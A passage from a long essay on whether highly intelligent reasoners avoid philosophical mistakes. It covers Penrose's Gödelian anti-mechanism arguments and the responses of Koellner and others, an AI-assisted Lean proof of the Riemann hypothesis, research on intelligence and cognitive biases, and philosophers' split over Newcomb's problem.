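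Gödel had avoided the mistake. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle, or both. He added that a machine might match the mind exactly, but then people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. Privately he was convinced that minds surpass machines, and he expected somebody to prove it one day, but he didn't think he had done so himself.

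### Penrose's defence and Koellner's theorem

Penrose wrote *Shadows of the Mind* partly to answer objections like these, and he stated his conclusion more carefully there. He argued that mathematicians do not discover mathematical truths by using a "knowably sound" algorithm. Chalmers accepts this. But mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound, so Penrose needed a separate argument against this.

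Penrose argued that we could see that F is sound, because it would consist of axioms that we could see to be true and rules that we would hardly rely on if we found them fundamentally dubious. Chalmers replied that a simulation of a whole brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into a list, but the resulting rules may be as complicated as the program, and then nobody can see by inspection that they are valid.

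Penrose (1996) answered his critics in the journal Psyche. He conceded that an algorithm of this kind was logically possible but found it very implausible. He argued that natural selection could not have given our remote ancestors an algorithm for subtle questions about infinite sets, because such questions never affected their survival. It must instead have favoured a general quality of understanding. Bentham's Bulldog uses the same observation to argue that philosophical ability was a by-product of general reasoning. Penrose adds that understanding is not computational, but nothing about evolution supports this, since a computational general ability would explain the history equally well.

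Koellner showed that a better version of the original argument could not have succeeded either. He granted Lucas and Penrose very generous assumptions about an idealised mathematician. This person knows every truth of elementary logic, knows whatever follows by simple logical steps from other things they know, knows only truths, and knows that they know them. Koellner combined these assumptions with axioms for arithmetic and for truth in a formal system called EAT. Gödel's either-or conclusion is a theorem of EAT. Koellner then drew on results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson to sort out three claims that are easy to confuse:

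| Claim | Compatible with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly the mathematics that the idealised mathematician can know | Yes |
| The mathematician knows that some machine does this | Yes |
| There is a particular machine that the mathematician knows to do this | No |

Similarly, a player can know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one. Koellner suggests that people who thought they had refuted the first claim may have had a good argument against the third. Since the first claim is compatible with the assumptions, no argument that uses only those assumptions can show that the mind is not a machine. Lucas and Penrose never listed all their assumptions, so Koellner can't rule out that they had another one in mind, but he finds it hard to see what it would be.

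### The new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that avoids the original difficulty. Penrose regarded it as the central one, and complained in 1996 that of his nine commentators in Psyche only Chalmers had addressed it. It runs roughly as follows, where "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of proof open to people":

1. Suppose I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
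2. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. On our supposition the added statement is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. By Gödel's theorem, G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true if I am F. Since F captures my methods and F′ adds the assumption that I am F, F′ should prove whatever I can work out from that assumption, including G(F′).
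5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever F is.

Here the mathematician trusts their own methods and only supposes that F captures them, so nobody has to inspect F. Chalmers thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws in the earlier ones, and at first he could find no knockdown refutation.

His eventual diagnosis, which he credits largely to Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators, is that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption for the contradiction. Imagine a reasoner who knows basic arithmetic, notices what they believe, accepts the simple logical consequences of their beliefs, and is certain of never believing a contradiction. Gödel's method of construction yields a sentence H that is equivalent to "I do not believe H". (Chalmers calls it G.) The reasoner can now argue:

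1. If I believed H, I would notice that I believed it.
2. But H is equivalent to "I do not believe H", so I would believe that as well, and my beliefs would contradict each other.
3. I am certain that this never happens. So I do not believe H.
4. Since H is equivalent to that, H is true, and now I believe it.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, even though the reasoner never assumed that they were a machine. The contradiction comes from the reasoner's certainty about their own consistency. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound but cannot know it beyond doubt.

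Penrose replied that this goes too far, because mathematicians obviously do trust their methods of proof. To avoid the paradox, he restricted the methods to statements that some specified computation never halts, which he called P-sentences. He then described an imaginary reasoner, not itself a computer, who asserts exactly the true P-sentences. This reasoner can privately trust all its own assertions without contradiction, because H is not a P-sentence and so the reasoner never has to judge it.

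The example shows that trusting oneself need not be contradictory. It is less clear that the restriction makes the argument work. Although G(F′) is a P-sentence, the mathematician derives it from "I am F", which is a claim about what people can prove, not about whether a computation halts. The mathematician therefore has to trust reasoning that goes beyond P-sentences. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro reached a similar verdict in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003). According to him, the argument seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent, and the usual restrictions either break the reasoning or add presuppositions. Stern (2018), in *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of Penrose's argument. He built a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy yields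 a sound argument, but he considers that argument implausible because it exploits a pathological feature of the theory.

Koellner's sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), formalised the new argument in DTK, a system for reasoning about the truth of sentences that themselves mention truth. To avoid paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true", DTK treats some sentences as indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false, and permits the step from a proved sentence to "this is known" only for determinate ones. Penrose's argument takes this step with indeterminate sentences, so it is invalid in DTK. Koellner also proved that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's conclusion.

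A small dispute over the argument continues. Corradini and Galvan (2022) argue in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* that the disputed steps become legitimate if one reads the formulas as only about arithmetic. Corradini and Galvan (2024) prove a weaker result than Penrose wanted in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*. They show that any formal system must differ from the human mind in what it can prove, but the difference may lie outside pure mathematics, and a machine might prove mathematical statements that no person could ever know. In that case, people could never know that the machine was consistent.

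### Corrections that Penrose accepted

In his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Feferman pointed out a series of technical errors. For example, Penrose claimed that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. Feferman's counterexample is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot contradict the new axiom. But the system's Gödel sentence implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so adding it produces a contradiction. Penrose was also wrong about the logical form of omega-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency. Feferman thought these errors should make readers wary, but judged that correcting them all would not change Penrose's main case.

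Penrose readily accepted the technical corrections. He said he had misunderstood what Gödel originally proved, and that he usually gathered a few key points from other people's work and then thought mostly alone. He did not accept the criticism of his informal premise, and in the same reply he wondered why so few people considered that the argument might be right. Almost three decades later, he still believed that consciousness goes beyond computable physics, as he said in a 2024 talk that the physics institute FQxI posted in November 2026 (FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*).

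Penrose was answering the same set of reviews in both cases, so the difference probably lies in the kind of criticism. A counterexample settles a claim about formal systems, but a determined author can always find another reply on whether people could know that their own reasoning is consistent, and Penrose found several good ones. Isolation may have made this worse. He wrote that he had only comparatively recently learned of many of the ways around the argument, although the philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised the consistency objection with Lucas before 1961.

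It is harder to accuse Penrose of starting with the conclusion he wanted. He recalled that his view was close to what people now call strong AI, the idea that a suitable program would have a mind, until he learned the details of Gödel's theorem in a course at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953. Nor did his critics reject the argument merely because they disliked its conclusion. Feferman considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, and Gödel thought that minds surpass machines, but neither believed that the theorem proved him right. This makes the case better evidence of a mistake than most philosophical disagreements are. It is still only one case, and Gödel, who was at least as able a logician as anyone who made the mistake, did not make it.

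### Machines that prove theorems

Penrose expected that computers would never match human mathematical understanding, and recent AI systems have made that much harder to believe. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) notes that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. They can also discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people. Nobody built in a special capacity for self-reference, which came as a by-product of training on text about everything else. In 1996 Penrose saw no good reason to expect AI systems that learn their own procedures to find an algorithm equal to human mathematics. Language models learn in roughly this way. Aaronson adds that Penrose could still be right that consciousness depends on exotic physics, since nobody knows what it depends on.

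The Riemann hypothesis, which Koellner used in 2018 as an example of a question whose answer no one could see, has now been proved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. Alpöge says he guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news (2026), *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*). He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs (Kai Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). There is no readable version. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero (2026),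 *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

So people now know that Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added is consistent, but nobody sees it the way Penrose's mathematician was supposed to see the truth of G(F). This weakens the idea that mathematical knowledge depends on an insight that only conscious minds have. It doesn't strictly refute Penrose, because he was writing about everything people could establish in principle, and because Alpöge steered the search.

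Lean would have caught the original mistake. Someone formalising the argument could prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)", but the checker would reject G(F) on its own until they added "F is consistent" as an assumption. Lean cannot establish whether that assumption is justified. In mathematics too, people still have to check that the formal statement proved in Lean is the theorem they meant, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis is. They have no such agreement about what it means for an idealised person to be able to know something. Koellner had to choose axioms for this, and he doubts that the debate is well posed.

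Dai argues that philosophy has no formal models like those of mathematics. This area of philosophy now has some, but Reinhardt published the first results that Koellner relies on in 1985, more than twenty years after Lucas's paper. Penrose had the skill to formalise his own argument, but he left that to others. An AI system good at formalising might do such work much faster, and it could routinely put its own philosophical arguments into a form where every assumption is visible.

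Training on proofs would not by itself teach a system to choose its assumptions well, because a proof checker rewards any valid derivation, whatever it starts from. A system could become superhuman at deriving conclusions, which Penrose mostly did correctly, and still be no better than he was at choosing assumptions. But developers could train a system to mark which steps of an argument it has proved and which it has assumed. A grader can often check these labels without knowing whether the assumptions are true. Gödel made the same distinction when he believed that minds surpass machines but claimed to have proved only something weaker.

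## Intelligence scores and biased reasoning

Penrose and the laureates are individual cases, and nobody knows how often equally able people make mistakes like theirs. Psychologists give reasoning tasks to hundreds of people and check whether those with higher intelligence scores make fewer errors. The tasks don't cover philosophical judgment as a whole, but several detect faults that matter in philosophy, such as changing a verdict when only the wording changes or judging arguments by whether one likes the conclusion.

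Most of the tasks come from a research programme that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky started in the early 1970s to study biases, which are errors that people make in a predictable direction. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) gives the example of a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every infected person but is also positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. How likely is it that a randomly chosen person with a positive result has the virus? The most common answer is 95 per cent. The right answer is about 2 per cent, because among 1,000 people, one infected person and about 50 healthy people test positive. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because people ignore how rare the virus is.

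Keith Stanovich, of the University of Toronto, and Richard West, of James Madison University, have studied for decades whether intelligence protects people from such errors. They conclude that it often doesn't.

### Which biases shrink with ability

Stanovich and West's best-known evidence is in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), which reports seven studies of university students. They used scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, as a stand-in for intelligence. This is reasonable because Frey and Detterman (2004) found that SAT scores correlate at about 0.8 with general intelligence as estimated from a separate set of tests. Many classic biases were unrelated to SAT scores. In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found four biases that were weaker in students with higher scores.

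| Bias | What people do | Weaker in high scorers? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Respond differently to the same facts in different words | No |
| Anchoring | Let an arbitrary number pull their estimate towards it | No |
| Conjunction effect | Judge a detailed description likelier than a vaguer one that it includes | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Continue with something because of what they have already spent on it | No |
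| Omission bias | Prefer a harm that they allow to a smaller harm that they cause | No |
| Myside bias | Weigh evidence in favour of what they already believe | No |
| Denominator neglect | Prefer 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Guess "red" 70 per cent of the time when red comes up 70 per cent of the time | Yes |
| Belief bias | Call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
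| Matching bias | Test a rule by checking only the items that the rule mentions | Yes |

In each of the last four, the right answer follows from a short calculation or a rule of logic. In the probability matching task, for example, someone who always guesses red is right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who matches is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent.

To test for myside bias, Stanovich and West told one group of American students that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash. In that group, 78.4 per cent thought the United States should ban the car. They told a second group that the Ford Explorer, an American car, had this record and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51.4 per cent of that group thought Germany should ban it. The figures were real data for the Explorer.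 Students above the median in ability were just as biased as those below it.

Each student saw only one version, so the bias can be measured only as a gap between two groups, not as a score for each student. To see whether ability matters, the researchers have to compare the gap among high scorers with the gap among low scorers. With four equal groups, that comparison has twice the margin of error of the original gap, so a modest link with ability could easily go unnoticed in a single task, though it is less likely to go unnoticed in every one of many tasks. In related work, Stanovich and West looked at 15 questions on which students' circumstances influenced their opinions. For instance, smokers were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was not smaller in the more able group on any of the 15 questions.

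The experiments closest to philosophy asked students about moral controversies. In one, students graded other people's arguments about abortion. Experts rated the arguments about equal in quality, but students gave higher grades to those that supported their own side, and more able students did so just as much. In another, Toplak and Stanovich (2003) asked students to write arguments for and against claims such as that people should be allowed to sell their organs. Students wrote more arguments for their own side, whatever their ability. In the 1980s, the Harvard psychologist David Perkins found that more intelligent people thought of more arguments in total, but the number against their own position rose much less with intelligence.

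Some of this bias may not be an error. A student who has good reasons to think that a fetus is not a person is entitled to mark down an argument that assumes it is one. Americans may think that Germany should decide for itself whether to ban a dangerous car. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the bias was irrational. But if part of it was, and intelligence helped people to remove that part, the bias should have been at least somewhat smaller among the more able students.

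### When intelligence helps

Stanovich and West's explanation is that avoiding a bias takes three things. People need the relevant knowledge, such as a rule of probability. They have to notice that their first answer needs checking, and then hold it back while they work out a better one. Intelligence helps mostly with that last step, so it makes a difference mainly when the task includes a cue that the first answer might be wrong.

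Tests of logic usually tell people to set their own beliefs aside. A typical question asks whether this argument is valid: everything that people smoke is good for the health, people smoke cigarettes, so cigarettes are good for the health. The instructions tell people to assume that the premises are true and to judge only whether the conclusion follows. It does, and more intelligent people are better at seeing this. The students who graded arguments about abortion had no comparable instruction, and few people outside courtrooms ever get one.

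The Cognitive Reflection Test shows that the second step can fail on its own. Its most famous question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. When Shane Frederick introduced the test in 2005, many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10 cents, although any of them could have done the sum.

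LeBoeuf and Shafir found the same pattern with framing effects in 2003. They compared people who say they enjoy thinking hard with people who don't. The wording of the first version of a problem influenced both groups equally, but those who enjoy thinking were more consistent with their earlier answer when they later saw the second version. This only partly corrects the bias, because a person can stick to a first answer that the wording had already distorted. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) reviewed such studies and estimated that the true effect of thinking style on framing is between very small and small.

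Where the researchers could calculate ordinary correlations between intelligence and performance, the correlations were modest. Stanovich and West put them at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning, which means that intelligence accounts for about 4 to 12 per cent of the variation in performance (the square of the correlation).

The bat-and-ball problem has a clear right answer, but psychologists mark some other answers wrong using principles that are themselves disputed. One test of a principle is whether people come to accept it as they understand it better. Slovic and Tversky tried this in their 1974 paper *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* They gave students choices in which people tend to violate a standard principle of decision theory, which says roughly that a consequence shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. The students then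 read arguments for and against the principle, and most of those who had violated it continued to do so.

Stanovich and West returned to the idea in 1999 with more people and a wider range of tasks. On several tasks, people who read arguments for both sides moved towards the textbook answer more often than away from it, and more able people were more likely to have given that answer before reading the arguments. A similar shift on a philosophical question would be some evidence about the answer, and we could observe it without already knowing the answer. The evidence would be weak, though, because able students are also more likely to have learned the textbook answer in a class.

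The drift doesn't always go towards the right answer either. The virus problem is hard partly because people have to see that the rate of false positives matters. Stanovich and West (1998), in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, tested over 900 people and found that those who used this rate properly had higher ability scores. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (2023) found that, on base-rate problems, people with low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made errors that almost cancelled out, averaging −0.66. People with high scores made smaller errors, but these leaned the same way, averaging −11.9. Asking several clever people, or several copies of a clever system, would not average out a mistake they all share.

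### Blind spots and politics

People generally think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In a typical experiment, participants read a description of a bias and rate how prone to it they are and how prone the average person is. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that students with higher ability scores had slightly larger blind spots. Neither ability nor blind spot size generally predicted how students did on tests of the actual biases, so the higher scorers weren't simply right to think they were less biased.

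West and his co-authors found that only the blind spot was more common among able people. The New Yorker covered their paper under the headline "Why smart people are stupid", and many readers concluded that intelligence makes people more biased. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, objected that West and his co-authors said twice that most biases are *less* common among able people. The blind spot is still a bad bias to have in philosophy, where a thinker's own opinion of their reasoning is often the only check on it.

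Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that ability can make political disagreement worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed about 1,100 American adults tables of results. Some participants saw an imaginary trial of a skin cream, in which the rash got better in 223 patients who used the cream and worse in 75, and got better in 107 patients who did not use it and worse in 21. The cream did harm, since 75 per cent of the patients who used it improved, against 84 per cent of those who didn't, but it can seem to work because 223 is by far the biggest number. Other participants saw the same kind of table with different labels. The rows were cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen.

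More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most about the table. One possible explanation, which fits Stanovich and West's account well, is that everybody starts with the tempting answer and an unwelcome conclusion prompts them to check it. Of those who check, only the more numerate find the mistake.

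Kahan's claim that ability increases polarisation is doubtful, because later studies have not supported it. Ballarini and Sloman failed to replicate the finding in 2017. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large random sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. But this also means that more numerate people were no less prone to motivated reasoning, and Stanovich and West had already found the same for myside bias.

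### The effect of measurement error

The best challenge to Stanovich and West is that their tests may be unreliable. A bias test often consists of a few trick questions, and a person might get a different score on another day. The more a score depends on luck, the less strongly it can correlate with anything else. According to a standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two tests, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise).

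*Overemphasized “g”* (2017) argued that researchers who want to separate rationality from intelligence must first show that their bias measures are reliable and correlate well with each other. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) came closer to meeting this standard in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the city of Atlanta. About half had been to college. Each person took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality over several two-hour sessions.

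The rationality tests were noisy, with reliabilities between 0.44 and 0.69, compared with 0.72 to 0.91 for the ability tests. One of them asked people to guess which group a person belongs to, given a description of the person and the number of people in each group. If 996 of 1,000 people are women, a person chosen at random is very probably a woman, even if the description sounds like a man. Scores on this test correlated at 0.33 with scores on Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning with abstract patterns. The two tests had reliabilities of 0.46 and 0.81, so the formula gives an estimated true correlation of 0.33 / √(0.46 × 0.81), or about 0.54.

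Burgoyne and colleagues used a more elaborate method, which estimates what several tests of the same ability have in common and leaves out the noise peculiar to each. They also found a correlation of 0.54, in their case between rationality and general intelligence. That is well above the range Stanovich and West gave, but it leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in rationality unexplained. When the researchers forced the correlation to be 1, as it would be if the two were the same thing, the model fitted the data significantly worse. The rationality tests still had something in common after the researchers removed the influence of general intelligence.

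This figure is less reliable than it looks. Burgoyne and colleagues had to leave out one of the four tests, a set of problems like the one about the virus, on which the more able people were *further* from the right answer. Nobody quite knows why. On another test, in which people choose two of four cards to turn over to check a rule, the average score was 0.74 out of 10. Choosing two cards at random would have averaged about 1.7, so the tempting choice was misleading nearly everybody, which left little difference between people to measure. What remained was mostly a test of probabilistic reasoning.

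Stanovich's own later work also points to a fairly close relation between intelligence and rational thinking. He developed the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a set of 20 subtests, with West and Toplak. Burgoyne and colleagues note that scores on it correlated at 0.695 with a short test of verbal ability. Timothy Bates went further in *Cognitive Rationality Is Heritable and Lies under General Cognitive Ability* (2024). Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022) took a middle position, finding a weak common factor behind performance on bias tasks and attributing most of it to numeracy and open-minded thinking.

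The two sides disagree less than their main claims suggest, because they mostly use different tasks. For example, Stanovich and West find no relation between ability and the conjunction effect when each student sees only one description. In Burgoyne's version, people saw two descriptions side by side, that Linda is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and chose the likelier one. Seeing both gives people a chance to notice that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Scores on this version had one of the highest correlations with the ability tests, including 0.39 with Raven's matrices. Stanovich and West's explanation predicts this difference between the two versions, and a better measure of intelligence would not have removed it.

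Another objection is that Stanovich and West mostly studied students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, which also lowers correlations. If students have two-thirds of the usual spread in intelligence, a correlation of 0.20 among them would be about 0.29 in the whole population. This adjustment leaves a correlation of zero unchanged, and several of the myside bias results were zero. Burgoyne and colleagues did not test myside bias, but they cite it as an example of a bias that does not correlate with cognitive ability.

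### Wise reasoning

These tests all look for errors, but Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, has tried to measure good reasoning about questions without a textbook answer. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues asked adults of different ages to read letters to an advice column and stories about conflicts between social groups, then say how they thought each situation would develop and why. Raters scored the answers for features such as considering several points of view, expecting change, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and looking for a compromise. Older people scored higher on average, although scores on tests of abstract reasoning fall with age.

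In *A Route to Well-Being: Intelligence Versus Wise Reasoning* (2013), Grossmann, Na and colleagues then studied a random sample of Americans. People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, even after controlling for verbal ability. Intelligence had no such association. In 2014, Grossmann and Ethan Kross found that people reason more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own. The difference disappeared when people thought about their own situation from an outsider's point of view. As with framing and myside bias, how well people reasoned depended partly on whether something prompted them to step back.

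This measure is probably the closest anyone has come to scoring something like philosophical judgment in ordinary people, but it rewards a style of answering. Someone who correctly says that one side of a dispute is simply right gets few points for compromise. A fluent writer could also learn to mention several perspectives in every answer without weighing any of them, and language models can do this easily.

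### What a correlation implies for the very able

The earlier illustrations used invented correlations, and these studies allow more realistic ones. As before, if intelligence and another trait have a correlation of *r*, someone *z* standard deviations above average in intelligence will on average be *r* × *z* above average in the other trait, with a spread of √(1 − *r*²). At *z* = 4, which about one person in 32,000 reaches, three possible correlations give the following results:

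| Correlation | Expected level of the other trait | Chance of being above average | Chance of being 2 or more above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 66% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.54 | 2.2 | over 99% | 58% |

The first row assumes too high a correlation with intelligence if the other trait is resistance to myside bias. The second row's correlation of 0.3 is close to those that Stanovich and West report for probabilistic reasoning, and the third row uses Burgoyne's estimate. For the second row, 1.2 divided by √(1 − 0.3²) is about 1.26, and 90 per cent of a bell curve lies above the point 1.26 standard deviations below its middle.

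Being above average is a low bar for anyone whose philosophical advice other people will follow, so the last column shows the chance of being in roughly the top 2 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, four out of five people at this extreme level of intelligence would not reach the top 2 per cent. With a correlation of 0.54, about two out of five would not.

These figures assume that both traits follow a bell curve, that the relation between them is a straight line, and that individuals vary around the line equally at every level. None of the studies can check this at *z* = 4. A random sample of 331 people has about a 1 per cent chance of including anyone that high. The table is therefore an extrapolation even for people.

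The correlation between intelligence and good reasoning in people is much weaker evidence about AI systems. A correlation describes how people differ from one another, and it doesn't show what would happen to one trait if somebody raised the other by a new method. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but giving a child bigger shoes wouldn't improve their reading. Intelligence and probabilistic reasoning might go together in people partly because schooling develops both. If so, developers could make a system far more capable in mathematics without improving its judgment as much as the human pattern would suggest. They could also improve its judgment more than that by training for both.

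An AI system also doesn't have a single *z*, because its strengths are often much more uneven than a person's. It could be at *z* = 6 on one test and below average on another, so its place on the human scale would depend on which tests the evaluator chose.

Stanovich and West's explanation applies to AI systems better than their numerical results do, although whether language models have these biases is a separate empirical question. If able reasoners fail mainly because nothing prompts them to check, developers can supply the check from outside. They could give two versions of a question, such as the ones about the German car and the Ford Explorer, to separate copies of a system and compare the answers, which people can't easily do with themselves. They could also ask one copy to grade an argument about abortion and another to grade an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. These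 tests would catch inconsistency with little effort, but someone would still have to decide which pairs of questions should get the same answer.

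## Newcomb's problem and why able reasoners disagree

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The arguments for its two answers are short, and people who know both well still disagree. Logicians could point to the exact step where Penrose's argument fails, but nobody has found such a step in either of these arguments.

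There are two boxes in front of you. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before you arrived, a predictor that is nearly always right guessed which you would do. It put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. You know all of this, and the predictor can no longer change anything.

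| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The two arguments

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the closed box holds a million dollars or nothing. The predictor has already acted, so your choice can't change what is in the box. A friend who could see inside it would want you to take both boxes in either case.

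The argument for one-boxing starts from how much money you should expect to leave with. Call the predictor's accuracy *p*, and assume that it is equally accurate whichever choice people make. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000

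One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000 × *p* is greater than 1,001,000, which means the predictor has to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

Two-boxers accept this arithmetic but think it uses the wrong probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that the million is already in the closed box. Your choice can't affect what is in the box, so they use the same *q* for both choices. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. One-boxers instead use the probability of finding the million *given* each choice, which treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor did.

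Philosophers have turned these two ways of calculating into general theories. Causal decision theorists choose the act they expect to cause the best results, while evidential decision theorists choose the act they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains, the dispute is over whether a rational agent should choose acts for the evidence they provide or for their effects. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) instead describes it as a clash between maximising expected value and the principle of dominance, which tells you to take an option that is better in every circumstance. Two-boxers would object, because they maximise expected value too.

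Each side can point to a case that is embarrassing for the other. Suppose a gene causes heart attacks and also makes people get up late. Getting up late is then evidence that you are at risk of a heart attack, but getting up early wouldn't remove the gene. Evidential decision theorists still seem to have a reason to set an early alarm. They usually reply that noticing how much you want to stay in bed already tells you everything about the gene that getting up late could.

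One-boxers ask why, if two-boxing is rational, two-boxers nearly always leave with only $1,000. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection, and the notes to *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, list several discussions of it. Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards one-boxers, and that every one-boxer still passes up $1,000 they could have taken.

### How philosophers divide

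In 2009 and 2020, the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Surveys, which ask professional philosophers for their views on well-known questions. The 2009 survey covered 99 departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 931 philosophers completed it. The 2020 survey went to 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. Of those who completed it, 714 skipped the question about Newcomb's problem or were not familiar enough with it, which left 1,071 answers, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. The 2020 figures for decision theory specialists come from a forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

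| Group | One box | Both boxes | Share of two-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, all 931 respondents | 21.3% | 31.4% | 60% |
| 2009, 31 decision theorists | 25.8% | 61.3% | 70% |
| 2020, 1,071 who answered | 31.2% | 39.0% | 56% |
| 2020, 48 decision theorists | 21% | 73% | about 77% |

The first row has lower percentages partly because it includes people who skipped the question. When Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments and counted answers in the same way, the share of one-boxers went only from 21.3 to 20.1 per cent in eleven years, and the share of two-boxers from 31.4 to 31.2. Philosophers also know roughly how their colleagues divide. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked some of them to guess the results. The average guess was that 60 per cent of those who chose an answer would take both boxes, and nearly 60 per cent did.

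Specialists clearly prefer two boxes, but only about 45 of them chose a side in 2020, so the margin of error is around 12 percentage points in each direction.

### Is two-boxing bad philosophy?

Dai counts two-boxing, the popular answer, as bad philosophy, and the post with the 2020 figures calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". Both judgments assume that one-boxing is correct, which is the point in dispute. A two-boxer could read the same table as a sign that philosophers improve with training, and could cite Dai as a very able person who gets the problem wrong.

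Dai has worked on decision theory for many years and developed his own theory, but his opinion is also the usual one on LessWrong, where he writes. In a 2012 survey of the forum's readers, 61.4 per cent said they would take one box and 6.6 per cent said they would take both. Almost all the forum's posts about decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it, so each community may be passing on its own answer.

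Counting specialists doesn't settle the matter either. In the 2009 survey, philosophy undergraduates were split about evenly, with 18 per cent for one box and 16 per cent for both, while faculty leaned towards two boxes and decision theorists leaned further that way. We would see this pattern if studying the problem led people to the right answer, but also if students learned two-boxing from their teachers, or if people who found causal decision theory attractive were more likely to specialise in it. Something like this evidently happens in the philosophy of religion. In 2020, 78 per cent of specialists who took a side believed in God, against 17 per cent of other philosophers, and few of the others would take this as strong evidence that God exists.

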